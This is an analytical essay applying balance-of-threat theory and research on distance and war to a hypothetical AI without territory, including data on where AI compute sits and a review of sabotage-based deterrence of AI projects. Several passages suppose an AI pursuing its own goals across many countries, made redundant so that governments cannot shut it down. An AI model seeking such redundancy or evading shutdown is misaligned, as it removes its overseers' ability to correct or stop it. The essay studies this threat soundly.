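# Geographic proximity and the perceived threat of an AI without territory

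## Proximity in balance-of-threat theory

Balance-of-threat theory explains how states choose their allies. Stephen Walt, an American political scientist, proposed it in a 1985 article and developed it at length in a 1987 book, *The Origins of Alliances*. According to the theory, governments ally against the foreign power that looks most dangerous to them, which is often not the strongest. Walt thought geographic proximity was one of four factors that make a power look dangerous, so that of two equally strong powers, the nearer one is more alarming.

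Walt was writing about states, which have fixed locations, whereas a capable enough AI system might not have a particular location. Such a system could act on its own goals, run in data centres in dozens of countries and operate inside their electricity and payment networks without governing any land. This kind of non-territorial AI is hypothetical, and there seems to be no published study of what Walt's proximity factor implies for it. The implications have to be inferred, mostly from how governments have judged one another, and they depend in large part on what exactly Walt claimed about distance and what he left open.

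### From the strongest power to the most threatening one

Walt was revising balance-of-power theory, which starts from the fact that no authority stands above states. A weak state therefore cannot be sure how a strong one will use its strength, so it is safest to treat strength itself as the danger. Kenneth Waltz, a different scholar, gave the theory its standard modern statement in 1979, arguing that lesser states that have a choice will join the weaker camp because "it is the stronger side that threatens them". Strength here means material things such as population, wealth, natural resources and armed forces.

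In *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation*, Walt (1988) quoted the claim that states join the weaker side and gave figures that fit it badly. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of world industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia left the war and the United States joined it, the share opposing Germany rose to 51.7%. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. If governments simply joined the weaker side, several of these would have sided with Germany. Walt argues that they opposed Germany because its behaviour made it more dangerous to all of them, even though it was weaker in total.

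Walt revised balance-of-power theory by treating power as one of four sources of threat. In *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"*, Walt (2002) discussed all four while asking why no coalition had formed against the United States after the Cold War. Aggregate power is the sum of a state's resources. In 2001 the United States produced about a quarter of the world's output and spent as much on defence as the next nine countries combined. Proximity is how close a power is geographically to the state judging it. The major powers of Europe and Asia are close together, and Walt thought this made them worry more about each other than about the United States.

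Offensive capability is narrower than power and covers the specific means of attacking another state's territory or upsetting its politics, such as long-range mobile forces or an ideology that might spread. Chinese and Russian leaders protested American plans for a national missile shield because the shield threatened to weaken their own deterrents. The remaining source of threat, perceived intentions, is what other governments believe a state wants. Europe, for example, responded slowly to Nazi Germany until events had removed any doubt about Hitler's aims.

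A government that sees a threat can balance against it, externally by forming alliances or internally by building up its own capabilities. It can also bandwagon, which means aligning with the source of the threat, or pass the buck, which means leaving other states to oppose it. Walt thought buck-passing was the preferred response to most threats when another state could take on the task. When none can, major powers balance. They avoid bandwagoning because it requires trusting a threatening power to stay benevolent, and intentions change. Very weak states bandwagon more readily because their opposition would do little to alter the outcome.

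Whether states usually balance or bandwagon matters a great deal for policy. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) describes the picture of world politics that goes with each habit. If states bandwagon, the world resembles a machine of interlocking wheels, and a small local upset can spread through the whole of it. If they balance, the world consists of many separate, self-regulating balances, and a prudent great power can limit its commitments to places where its core interests lie.

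In 1988 Walt tested the theory on the alliance policies of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. After the Second World War, Soviet troops stayed in Iran when British and American forces had left, and Moscow pressed Turkey for joint control of the Turkish Straits, which would have permitted Soviet bases there. Both countries resisted and looked to the United States for help. Iran did so even though it was promised very little. Dean Acheson, then undersecretary of state, told the American ambassador in Tehran that Iran's government was primarily responsible for the country's independence. Pakistan sought an American alliance mainly because of India. After China defeated India in a border war in 1962, India bought arms from Moscow and Washington, and Pakistan drew closer to China.

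Walt concluded that threat explained these choices better than raw power did. The pattern also suggests that proximity mattered, since the adversary was usually a neighbour and the ally was usually farther away. But it covers only four countries, and their neighbours also had border disputes with them or a record of pressuring them, so proximity never varied independently of these other factors.

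### What Walt claimed about distance

Walt wrote in 2002 that because the ability to project power declines with distance, "states that are nearby pose a ...". The economist Kenneth Boulding had already named the rate of that decline the loss-of-strength gradient. Walt's qualification "other things being equal" applies to each of the four sources of threat, which makes this a comparative claim. If two states have the same power, offensive capability and intentions, the closer one should seem more threatening. The claim does not imply that every neighbour is frightening or that every distant power is harmless.

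Walt's main example is the United States. The oceans make it hard for the United States to put an army on a foreign shore. They also make territorial disputes with other major powers less likely and allow it a more detached view of events elsewhere. This makes it an attractive ally, strong enough to be useful and far enough away to seem less threatening. Walt cites a European diplomat who said that Europeans could agree on American leadership but never on leadership by one of their own, because a European leader would be a hegemon.

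The Shah of Iran had made a similar point during the Second World War, when he told American officials that he valued the United States as a disinterested country, "having no contiguous frontiers and no selfish ends to serve in Iran". The statement is revealing, as Walt wrote in a 1988 article, but the Shah also had reason to flatter the Americans because he wanted their support.

Distance protects less as weapons reach further. Walt warned against overstating the effect of the oceans, because other governments did worry about America's ability to project force across them. He added that American ground troops in Europe or Asia are less threatening than the American capacity to strike targets virtually anywhere. This is a problem for anyone who reads proximity as physical presence, because the troops are close by while the more alarming bombers may be a continent away. Walt's theory treats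 this difference as a matter of offensive capability.

The theory assigns no weights to its factors, so it cannot be used to work out, for example, how many kilometres of distance offset an additional army division. Walt conceded in 2002 that nobody had devised a valid way to aggregate the components of threat, and that each is hard enough to measure separately. Governments faced the same difficulty in practice. Before the Second World War, the states of Central and Eastern Europe faced threats from Germany, from the Soviet Union and from each other, and did not balance vigorously against Germany. Walt expects states facing such diffuse threats to stay neutral or hedge.

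States' behaviour is a poor guide to the missing weights. Walt argued that a rise in a state's power makes others more inclined to balance only up to a point, after which they increasingly see resistance as futile. A government that does nothing about a powerful neighbour may therefore feel little threat, or may have given up on resisting.

Balance-of-threat theory assigns no weights to its factors, so there is no way to settle what revolutionary Iran shows about proximity. After 1979 Iran still had a long border with the Soviet Union, and its new rulers denounced both superpowers, but they ended a close relationship with the distant United States. Walt attributed this to domestic politics and ideology, and suggested in 1988 that as revolutionary fervour faded, Soviet proximity should push Iran back towards at least amicable relations with Washington. The Soviet Union dissolved three years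 later, so the forecast was never fairly tested. A critic can count the episode against the proximity factor, and a defender can reply that intentions outweighed distance.

The theory also concerns threats as governments perceive them, and governments make mistakes. After India and Pakistan fought in 1965, the Shah reportedly concluded that the United States would not help Iran if it were attacked. Walt points out that the Shah had misread the war, in which Pakistan, the American ally, was the main aggressor. Governments often misjudge intentions and fairly often misjudge power. Britain, for example, was still regarded as a superpower for a short while after 1945. Distance has been the hardest of the four sources of threat to misjudge, because anyone can measure it on a map.

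### Western Europe in 1950

The early Cold War is the standard case for explaining alliances by threat rather than power. According to Walt's 1988 article, the United States produced about 40% of gross world product in 1950 and the Soviet Union about 13.5%. The United States also had far superior naval and air power and a clear advantage in deliverable atomic weapons. By Waltz's rule, Western Europe should have turned to Moscow for protection, but most of its governments had signed the North Atlantic Treaty with Washington the year before. In the late 1980s, the United States and its allies still had more than three times the national product of the Soviet Union and its allies, and nearly twice the population.

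Proximity is an obvious explanation, since Soviet divisions stood in eastern Germany and the United States lay across an ocean, but the other factors would have had the same effect. Much of the Soviet Union's strength was in its land army, which could seize a neighbour's territory, and its pressure on Iran and Turkey had given other governments reason to suspect its aims. Walt described the Soviet Union as combining power, proximity, offensive capability and aggressive intentions. The case is therefore good evidence that power alone does not decide alliances, but rather weak evidence about proximity. Isolating the effect of proximity would require two powers alike in everything except location, and there have been few such pairs.

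Walt also does not spell out where proximity is measured from, which matters more for an AI than it did for him. In 1950 the United States had soldiers in Western Europe too, so the Americans would have counted as near if proximity meant the position of a power's forces. Walt treats them as distant because their home was distant. Reinforcements had to cross the Atlantic, and an ocean lay between the host governments and any American attempt to rule them. His use of the factor only makes sense if the measurement starts from a homeland.

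### An AI with no homeland

A non-territorial AI would have hardware in many states but no capital or home base from which its strength could fade with distance. An analyst could set its distance at zero, because it is already inside the country, or leave the value blank. Walt's writings do not settle which is correct. His 2002 chapter discusses al-Qaeda as a danger to the United States but applies the four factors only to states. His separate concept of penetration, meaning covert or indirect influence on another country's domestic politics, also assumes that a foreign state does the influencing. The many separate balances that Schweller described are no easier to apply to something active in every region at once.

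Walt gave no formula for threat, so the effect of zero distance can't be calculated from his theory. Proximity has two roles in the theory. It raises an actor's threat level, meaning how threatening that actor appears to a given government. It also explains differences between governments, such as why Turkey had more to fear from Moscow in 1946 than Brazil did. An AI present in every country puts both roles in doubt. Its presence inside a country may not raise its threat level there the way the arrival of a hostile power next door would. And if it is equally near to every government, proximity may not explain why some react to it and others do not.

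## What nearness stands for: reach, contact, disputed land and attention

Proximity in Walt's theory stands in for other causes of fear, since a short distance between two countries does not frighten anyone by itself. Moscow's nearness alarmed Turkey in 1946 because Soviet troops could get there and the two governments disagreed over a strait. Among states, such causes usually occur together, so a map is a fair guide to all of them. With a non-territorial AI, some could be present without the others, and it would then matter which of them had made nearby states seem threatening.

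Pickering (2012), in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, reduces the large literature on distance and war to three analogies, for reach, contact and attention. Boxers cannot fight unless they can reach each other. Next-door neighbours quarrel more than people who live several houses apart. A boil on your own neck worries you more than a famine in China. Vasquez (1995), in *Why Do Neighbors Fight?*, adds another cause, that neighbours often want the same piece of land. Vasquez complains that peace researchers had long known that most wars begin between neighbours but ignored this as trivial, since states obviously fight those they can reach.

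Harvey Starr, another political scientist, divided the conditions for war into opportunity and willingness. *The Razor's Edge* (Cox, 2008), a review of research on neighbours and conflict, defines opportunity as the "possibility of interaction between entities or behavioral units of some kind" and willingness as the process by which leaders recognise an opportunity and choose conflict. Opportunity depends on technology and institutions as well as geography. War requires both opportunity and willingness, but even together they do not make it certain.

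Reach is almost purely a matter of opportunity. Disputed land and attention mostly affect willingness, since disputed land gives leaders a reason to fight and leaders respond to the dangers they notice. Contact affects both opportunity and willingness, because states that deal with each other constantly have more occasions to clash and more to clash about.

### Reach and the loss of strength

Boulding set out the loss-of-strength gradient in 1962 and summed it up as "the further, the weaker". In its simplest form it is a straight line:

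strength on arrival = home strength − (loss per km × distance)

Suppose state A has a strength of 100 at home and loses 10 for every 1,000 km, and state B has a strength of 60 at home.

| Distance from A to B | A's strength on arrival | B's strength at home | A's strength on arrival if it loses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 2,000 km | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| 4,000 km | 60 | 60 | 100 |
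| 6,000 km | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A is stronger than B in B's home territory if they are less than 4,000 km apart. At exactly 4,000 km they are equally strong there, and beyond that B is stronger, although it is much weaker overall. Boulding called a state unconditionally viable if no rival could be stronger than it in its home territory.

The gradient also divides the space between the two states. If B is 6,000 km away and loses strength at the same rate as A, both have a strength of 50 at a point 5,000 km from A and 1,000 km from B. A state's sphere of influence is the area where it is stronger. These units are invented, and nobody has found real ones. In 1962 Boulding thought strength was difficult but possible to measure, but by 1989 he had decided that measuring it was "virtually impossible".

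McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, describes why an army weakens as it moves away from home. Its supply lines get longer, so reinforcements arrive later, the enemy has more places to cut the lines, and the army has to use some of its own forces to guard them. The defender's lines are shorter and safer. The usual rule of thumb is that attackers need three soldiers for each defender, so the example above, in which any lead is enough, overstates A's chances. Distance also affects resolve, which the formula leaves out. Defenders are fighting for their homes, while attackers far from theirs usually have less at stake.

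Better transport flattens the gradient, and an intercontinental missile loses very little of its power over distance. But McCallion argues that technology has not made distance irrelevant, because most conventional wars still depend on getting ground troops to the enemy, and missiles are better at punishing a country than at conquering it. New weapons can even make the gradient steeper. Taiwan is about 100 miles from mainland China and more than 6,500 from San Diego, and American forces would have to cross waters within range of Chinese missiles, which can reach as far as Guam. McCallion favors a more restrained American foreign policy, which gives him a reason to stress the difficulty of distant wars, but his point about supply lines holds regardless.

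If the loss per kilometre falls to zero, as in the right-hand column of the table, A arrives with a strength of 100 wherever B is, so distance protects nobody. Boulding believed the world had already roughly reached this condition, and wrote that "there are no nooks, corners, or retreats left".

The subtraction could disappear in two ways for a non-territorial AI. The AI might already be running inside the country, which makes the distance zero, or it might act over networks from elsewhere without getting weaker, which makes the loss per unit of distance zero. The product of the two is zero in both cases, so for reach it hardly matters whether an analyst sets the AI's distance at zero or says distance does not apply.

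Distance no longer protects weak states from an AI that loses no strength on the way, but the AI still needs enough strength to exploit this. An AI with a strength of 50 cannot overmatch B's 60, in B's capital or anywhere else. Software that is present in every ministry and can do very little there has excellent reach but is no great danger.

Even nearby states are not always within each other's reach. Cox describes how Douglas Lemke excluded some bordering pairs of states from the study of war because difficult terrain and weak armies left them unable to attack each other. Reach can also be one-sided. Pickering cites Johan de Vree's remark that the holders of a good strategic position can reach their attackers much more easily than their attackers can reach them. Similarly, an AI might be able to disrupt a country whose government cannot reach most of the AI.

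### Contact and quarrels over land

Cox summarises three reasons why states deal more with nearby states than with distant ones. Dealings over a short distance cost less and take less time, and fewer other countries lie in between. McCallion adds that neighbours have overlapping concerns around their borders, and that disputes there can escalate over time.

Contact is a doubtful source of fear, however, because it also gives states something to lose. According to Cox, Vasquez objects that more dealings across a border may make two countries more cooperative, and economically interdependent states do tend to fight each other less. Vasquez also points out that if contact caused war, cheaper travel and trade should have produced more wars between distant countries, but the number of conflicts was falling. The fall is weak evidence, since much else changed over the same period. The objection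 about cooperation is harder to answer. A government that uses an AI every day to run its tax office may come to trust it through that frequent contact.

Vasquez objects to reach as an explanation of war for a different reason. Most states border at least one other state for very long periods but fight only some of the time, if at all. Reach may be necessary for war, but a border that stays put for a century cannot explain why war breaks out in one particular year. He thinks disputed land explains war better, because it gives neighbours a motive that distant states usually lack. He argues that such disputes can end in war if governments handle them badly, but don't have to.

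The evidence for this is fairly good. Vasquez and Henehan (2001), in *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, compared disputes over territory with disputes over policy and over who should govern. Territorial disputes were generally more likely to lead to war when they compared the periods before and after the end of the Second World War, and major and minor powers, separately. Reed and Chiba (2010), in *Decomposing the Relationship Between Contiguity and Militarized Conflict*, cite earlier research which found that explicit claims to territory were involved in more than a quarter of all militarised disputes since 1816, but in more than half of full-scale wars. Territory therefore seems to make a dispute more likely to escalate once it has begun.

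Researchers disagree about why. *Geography, Territory, and Conflict* (2020), a review of the field, lists several explanations, including a human instinct for territory, the material and symbolic value of land, and the difficulty of bargaining over it. If the cause is the difficulty of bargaining over something valuable, an AI that wants no land would pose this kind of threat only if it and the government had something else valuable to bargain over. If the cause is an instinct to defend one's own ground, a government might react to an intruder inside its borders whatever the intruder wants. No one seems to have checked whether software triggers that instinct.

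### How strongly nearness goes with war

The best-known statistical study, Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), examined how seven characteristics of pairs of states ("dyads") related to the outbreak of war between them, using all pairs from 1816 to 1965. One characteristic was contiguity, which means sharing a border or facing each other across a fairly narrow stretch of water. (The dataset most researchers use sets the limit at 150 miles, roughly what a sailing ship could cover in a day.) Contiguity had the strongest relationship with war, both when Bremer took the characteristics one at a time and when he analysed them together. The next strongest, in order, were the absence of an alliance, of an advanced economy, of democracy and of overwhelming superiority on one side, followed by the presence of a major power.

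The ranking is fragile. Ray (2005), in *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)*, points out that democracy overtook proximity as the strongest influence on war when Bremer added one factor, the presence of a dominant world power, in a 1993 paper. Ray also argues more broadly that models with so many factors are very hard to interpret. For example, allies look more likely to fight each other when alliance is considered alone, but less likely once the other factors are included. Bremer suspected that contiguity explained the reversal, but his models contain too many other factors to be sure.

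Ray's survey of later work supports the basic finding that neighbours fight more. Of eleven models that included contiguity, ten estimated that it raised the chance of conflict and one showed no significant effect. This finding is about as well supported as any in the field, but it is much less certain that nearness matters more than any other factor.

In *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, Beck, King and Zeng conjecture that results vary so much between articles because the supposed causes of conflict have tiny effects on most pairs of countries, and large, stable effects on the few pairs for which conflict was already likely. If they are right, the other causes may have much effect only where countries can reach each other. A broken alliance or a change in the military balance hardly matters between Bolivia and Nepal. An AI able to act in every country would have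 that reach everywhere, and other factors would then determine whether conflict followed.

### Distance from where?

Contiguity is a yes-or-no measure. To get a finer one, Pickering mapped the world's states for every year from 1946 to 2010 and calculated the distance between each pair in ten ways, including between their nearest points, between their farthest points, between their capitals, and from one state's capital to the other's border. The choice can make a large difference. The United States and Mexico share a long border and went to war in 1846, but the distance between their capitals, some 3,000 km, makes them look far apart.

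Pickering's main test covers 553,274 observations from 1946 to 2001, each a pair of states in one year. The pair was at war in only 294 of them. His results tables cover six of the ten measures, along with an older hybrid of two of them, and in every case greater distance went with less war. His figures for the nearest-points measure imply that the odds of war fall by about 27% with each additional 1,000 km. The implied chance of war in a given year is roughly 1 in 470 for two states that touch and roughly 1 in 10,000 for two states 10,000 km apart. Distance is the only explanatory variable in these models, so the estimates combine the effects of reach, contact, disputed land and attention with those of anything else that varies with distance.

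Pickering also compared close pairs, at the 5th percentile of distance, with distant pairs, at the 95th. In data for 1946 to 1998, the close pairs were 4.7 times as likely to be in a militarised dispute when he measured between nearest points, 24 times as likely when he measured between capitals, and 33 times as likely when he used average distance. Because the size of the effect depends on the measure, Pickering advises choosing the one that suits the hypothesis, which in practice means first deciding which cause one has in mind.

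Pickering measures distance from a state's mainland and leaves out its overseas military bases and most of its distant possessions. If he had counted French Guiana as part of France, France would have bordered Brazil, and the measurements would have been useless for testing whether strength declines with distance. Walt made the same assumption when he treated the United States as distant from Europe despite its troops there. An AI without territory would have outposts but no mainland, so it could not appear in a dataset like Pickering's.

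Some researchers define nearness without geography. Zhukov and Stewart, in *Choosing Your Neighbors*, note that any relationship between two countries can in principle measure nearness, including trade, an alliance or membership of the same organisations. Cox similarly wants to define neighbours more by common interests and communications. By some of these measures, an AI that handles a country's payments is a close neighbour.

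The evidence that neighbours fight comes from physical borders, and it does not apply to another kind of closeness just because we use the same word for both. Heavy trade is also a form of closeness, and it tends to go with peace. Zhukov and Stewart, who study how things like revolutions and policies spread between countries, recommend asking what has to pass between two countries, and by what route, before choosing a measure of closeness. It is useful to ask the same questions about an AI without territory.

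### Neighbours react differently

Reed and Chiba come closest to separating the causes statistically. They used 464,953 yearly observations of pairs of states from 1885 to 2000. Neighbours had a 6.3% chance of beginning a new militarised dispute in a given year, about 39 times the 0.16% chance for other pairs.

They then borrowed a method that labour economists use to study the pay gap between men and women. Part of that gap may exist because men and women differ in education and experience, and part because employers reward the same education and experience differently. In the same way, neighbours may fight more because they differ from other pairs in measurable ways, such as their trade, their alliances or the balance of their forces. Or they may react differently to the same circumstances. In simplified form:

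gap = (difference in characteristics × non-neighbours' reactions) + (neighbours' characteristics × difference in reactions)

Reed and Chiba split the gap by calculating the risk for an imaginary pair with the characteristics of typical neighbours and the reactions of typical non-neighbours. That risk was about 1.4% a year. Characteristics therefore account for the rise from 0.16% to 1.4%, about 20% of the gap. The distance between capitals accounts for about half of that share. Reactions account for the rise from 1.4% to 6.3%, the remaining 80% or so.

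For example, neighbours with roughly equal forces were about 100 times as likely to get into a dispute as equally matched states that were not neighbours. Reed and Chiba conclude that states watch their neighbours carefully for changes and are fairly unresponsive to the same changes far from home. We would expect this from the analogy of the boil.

The 80% includes every difference between neighbours and other pairs that the model's eight characteristics fail to capture, including disputed land, so it does not measure attention alone. Reed and Chiba mention both territorial claims and closer attention as possible explanations, but their method cannot show how much is due to each. This is the most important gap in the evidence when applying it to an AI. If disputed land explains most of the 80%, the record of wars between neighbours has little bearing on an AI that governs no land, but if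 attention explains most of it, the perceived threat of an AI depends a good deal on what governments happen to notice.

### War is not the same as fear

All of these studies count wars or militarised disputes, whereas Walt's claim is about how threatening a power looks. Turkey was alarmed by the Soviet Union after 1945 but never fought it, so a study of wars records the pair as peaceful in every one of those years. The same is true of the Soviet Union and the main countries of Western Europe. A state may also start a war without much fear of its target. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but not because Kuwait looked dangerous. Data on pairs of states also usually do not record which state was afraid.

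Neighbouring states may also fight more often because they can reach each other more easily, even if they are no more hostile or afraid than distant states. Shared borders could therefore be associated with war even if nearness had no effect on perceived threat. Even two kinds of conflict can have different causes. In Bremer's 1993 results, as Ray reports them, alliances reduced the chance that two states would get into a militarised dispute but made no difference to the chance of war. Since disputes are an uncertain guide to wars, wars are probably an uncertain guide to fear as well.

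The statistics still have some bearing on perception, because governments know that most wars involve neighbours, and this presumably makes them warier of the states next door. Reed and Chiba's finding about reactions is closer to perception than a count of wars, since it concerns how states respond to the same facts about near and distant rivals. But it supports Walt's claim indirectly, and only for states.

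### What an AI would need

Each of the four causes implies a condition an AI would have to meet to give a government the same grounds for alarm as a nearby state does. These conditions are inferences from the research on states, and no study has tested them.

Disputed land is the hardest of these causes to apply to an AI, which may have no use for territory. An AI might still compete with people for something that only one side can control, such as a power station's output, a data centre or the final say over a payment network. It is not known whether people would fight over these as readily as over land.

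A threat may also be near without getting attention. People worry about a boil because it hurts and is easy to see. An infection without symptoms is just as close, but people don't worry about it until they test positive.

| Cause | Why nearness matters between states | What would have to be true of an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Armies lose less strength over short distances | It can act on things the country depends on, with enough strength to overcome the country's defences and little or no loss on the way |
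| Contact | Neighbours deal with each other more often and have more to quarrel about | It deals with the country's government or people constantly, and the dealings produce conflicts of interest that outweigh the benefits |
| Disputed land | Neighbours often claim the same territory | It wants exclusive control of something the government also wants to control, or its presence alone provokes a territorial reaction |
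| Attention | Governments watch events near home and respond to them more strongly | Officials know that it is there, regard it as an actor with goals of its own and treat what it does as happening at home |

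## In what sense an AI is everywhere or nowhere

Someone who describes an AI as "everywhere and nowhere" could mean that it governs no land, that it runs in many countries at once, that it can act at any distance without getting weaker, or that it has no single site whose destruction would end it. An AI could have some of these properties without the others, and each one changes a different part of Walt's argument about proximity. Short names help to keep them apart:

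- An AI is landless if there is no territory where it makes and enforces the rules.
- It is widespread if copies of it run on hardware in many countries at the same time.
- It has lossless reach if its power over a target does not depend on how far away its hardware is. In Boulding's terms, its loss-of-strength gradient is zero.
- It is redundant if it would keep running after the destruction of any one site.

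The definitions also fit things other than AI if we read "hardware" and "copies" loosely. A cloud service that runs from a single data centre serves a customer 10,000 km away about as well as one next door, but a fire at the data centre would end it. A new flu virus still confined to its country of origin is in thousands of people, so no one place is essential to it, but it can only infect people who come near a carrier. A diaspora is scattered across many countries, but it usually has little influence on a country's government unless enough of its members live there. A navy can patrol dozens of coasts at once, but it belongs to a state with land, and its ships become less effective as they get farther from port. If it has only one port for fuel and repairs, losing that port would eventually put it out of action.

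| Case | Landless | Widespread | Lossless reach | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service with one data centre | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Flu virus still in one country | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Diaspora | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Navy with one home port | No | Yes | No | No |

Two possible combinations are missing from the table. A government could own the cloud service, which would give a state with territory lossless reach. A navy with ports in several regions would be redundant and still belong to a state with territory. None of the four properties therefore guarantees any of the others.

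An AI without territory has no homeland from which to measure distance, as Walt did for states, and it avoids most disputes over borders. If the AI is widespread, or if its power does not weaken with distance, then distance protects no one from it. Redundancy affects whether frightened governments could get rid of the AI.

An AI running inside a country may be able to do the same damage there as one acting from abroad, but the government has different options against each. It can send police to a data centre on its own soil. It needs another government's help to reach hardware abroad, or has to attack it.

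A non-territorial AI is landless and widespread by definition. It may or may not be redundant, and its reach may not be quite lossless. Distance hinders software very little, since a signal in an optical fibre reaches the other side of the world in about a tenth of a second. But governments can block foreign traffic at the border, and nobody can remotely operate a power station that isn't connected to a network. Such an AI loses strength on its way to a target mostly because of barriers like these, which don't necessarily increase with distance.

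### Training, running and remote use

Whether an AI is "in" a country also depends on whether we mean where it was trained, where its files are stored or where it runs. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips working closely together, which process huge amounts of data and adjust the weights until the model performs well. Whoever holds the finished file can copy it. Running the model means loading the weights onto chips and sending it requests, and a single copy needs much less hardware than training did. Most users never have a copy and instead send their requests over the internet to one running somewhere else.

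Suppose a developer trains a model in Texas, a cloud company runs copies of it in Ireland, and Kenya's tax office sends its requests to Ireland. If the Texas site burned down after training, the tax office could carry on as before. If Ireland's government shut down the copies there, the tax office would have to stop work unless copies elsewhere took over. Kenya depends on the AI, but the hardware that runs it is abroad, where Kenya's government can't inspect it, seize it or switch it off.

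In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins sorted countries in a similar way, by which AI chips the six largest cloud companies offered for rent there in October 2023. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training, "Compute South" countries host older chips more useful for running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries host none. The companies had clusters of data centres in 39 countries, 30 of which had at least one cluster with AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 of the 101 clusters with AI chips.

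ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a later census that found AI chips in 132 clusters across 33 countries, 24 of which had the infrastructure for training. The earlier count left out custom chips such as Google's, so the two may not be strictly comparable. By either count, most countries host no AI chips of this kind. The censuses leave out companies' private data centres, and they count a cluster with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. They show fairly well where a customer could run an AI, but they are a poor guide to how much computing power each country has.

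### Where the computing power is

Today's AI systems are products from many companies, not a single actor with its own goals. But an AI without territory would need the same chips and networks, so where the hardware is now gives some idea of where such an AI could run.

That distribution is very uneven. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the American share of the AI computing power installed since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. The estimates are based on customs records. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new capacity was higher, at 78%, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news story about the same research. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful models.

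Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) call the American lead in computing power fragile, because electricity grids, permits and local opposition increasingly limit construction in the United States, while China and the Gulf states are trying to attract or build more computing power. For now, though, an AI that needed a great deal of it would have to run mostly in one country.

Within countries, fairly few sites hold much of the capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. By late November Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites, including 15 in Texas. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100s. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia launched in 2023, and researchers now use it as a unit of computing power. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has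 about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

A chip's location also does not determine who controls it. *人工智能计算主权*, a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities on "compute sovereignty", separates three questions: how much AI hardware is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supplied the chips. The answers can differ a lot. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Most of the leading AI developers rent their chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a chip's owner may not be its user.

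Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, looked at 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, mostly large ones, which made up 48% of the total value. For projects with reported AI uses, the American share of the value was 56%. These figures are rough because they come from public reports up to the third quarter of 2024, and the researchers could not identify any operator for 36% of the value. Even so, a government that pays for a data centre at home to reduce its dependence on foreigners may end up with one that an American company runs and that the US government can claim legal authority over.

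This legal authority does not give a government full control. Richardson and colleagues stress that several governments may claim power over the same data centre, and that the outcome depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the whole industry, from raw materials to finished services. It divides the industry into 137 elements and finds that Swiss companies supply nine of them, while only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, but four take place in Vietnam. Neither being home to the companies nor hosting the work is enough by itself to give a government control. If a non-territorial AI frightened other governments, they might therefore not know which host state to hold responsible.

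### Who uses AI

Use follows a different pattern. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was 28.8% in the richer countries of the "Global North" and 16.2% in the "Global South". It was over 70% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore. *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l'IA* (Rakt, 2026) reports from the same data that France had the fourth-highest share in the world, at 49.6%. The United States, which has most of the world's AI hardware, ranked 21st with 33%.

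At the other end, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* gives rates of AI use below 10% for some of the least developed countries in 2025, and estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet access or computing needed to use AI. "Everywhere" is an exaggeration even for use, which has spread much more widely than hardware. An AI would have nothing to act on in a village with no electricity, though it could still harm the people there indirectly, for example by disrupting food imports.

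Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymised data from its own platforms, scaled up to each country's population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China, where attitudes to an American-built AI are of particular interest. Anyone who used an AI product during the period counts as a user, whether they used it to write a birthday message or to run a hospital ward. The figures show how many people have contact with AI but very little about what would happen if it stopped working or turned hostile.

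### The argument that an AI project has an address

Some strategists think a dangerous AI would have a definite location, and that this is the most useful thing about it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that relies on being able to find AI projects and disable them. They are mainly concerned with a state that races to build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

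Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a project would threaten other states, because the state could use the AI to dominate its rivals if it kept control, and the AI would endanger everyone if it did not. Rivals would want to stop the project before it finished, so they could try espionage, then sabotage and cyberattacks, and as a last resort a physical attack on the data centre. They think the builder could not prevent this. Missiles can destroy a data centre above ground, and one deep underground could take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A government that expects sabotage therefore has a reason not to start the project. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

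The argument assumes that destroying the right site would stop the AI, so no copy can keep running elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues advise countries to build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would spare the population. If they are right, the AI is much like a conventional military threat, because it is on some state's soil and that state can be deterred or attacked.

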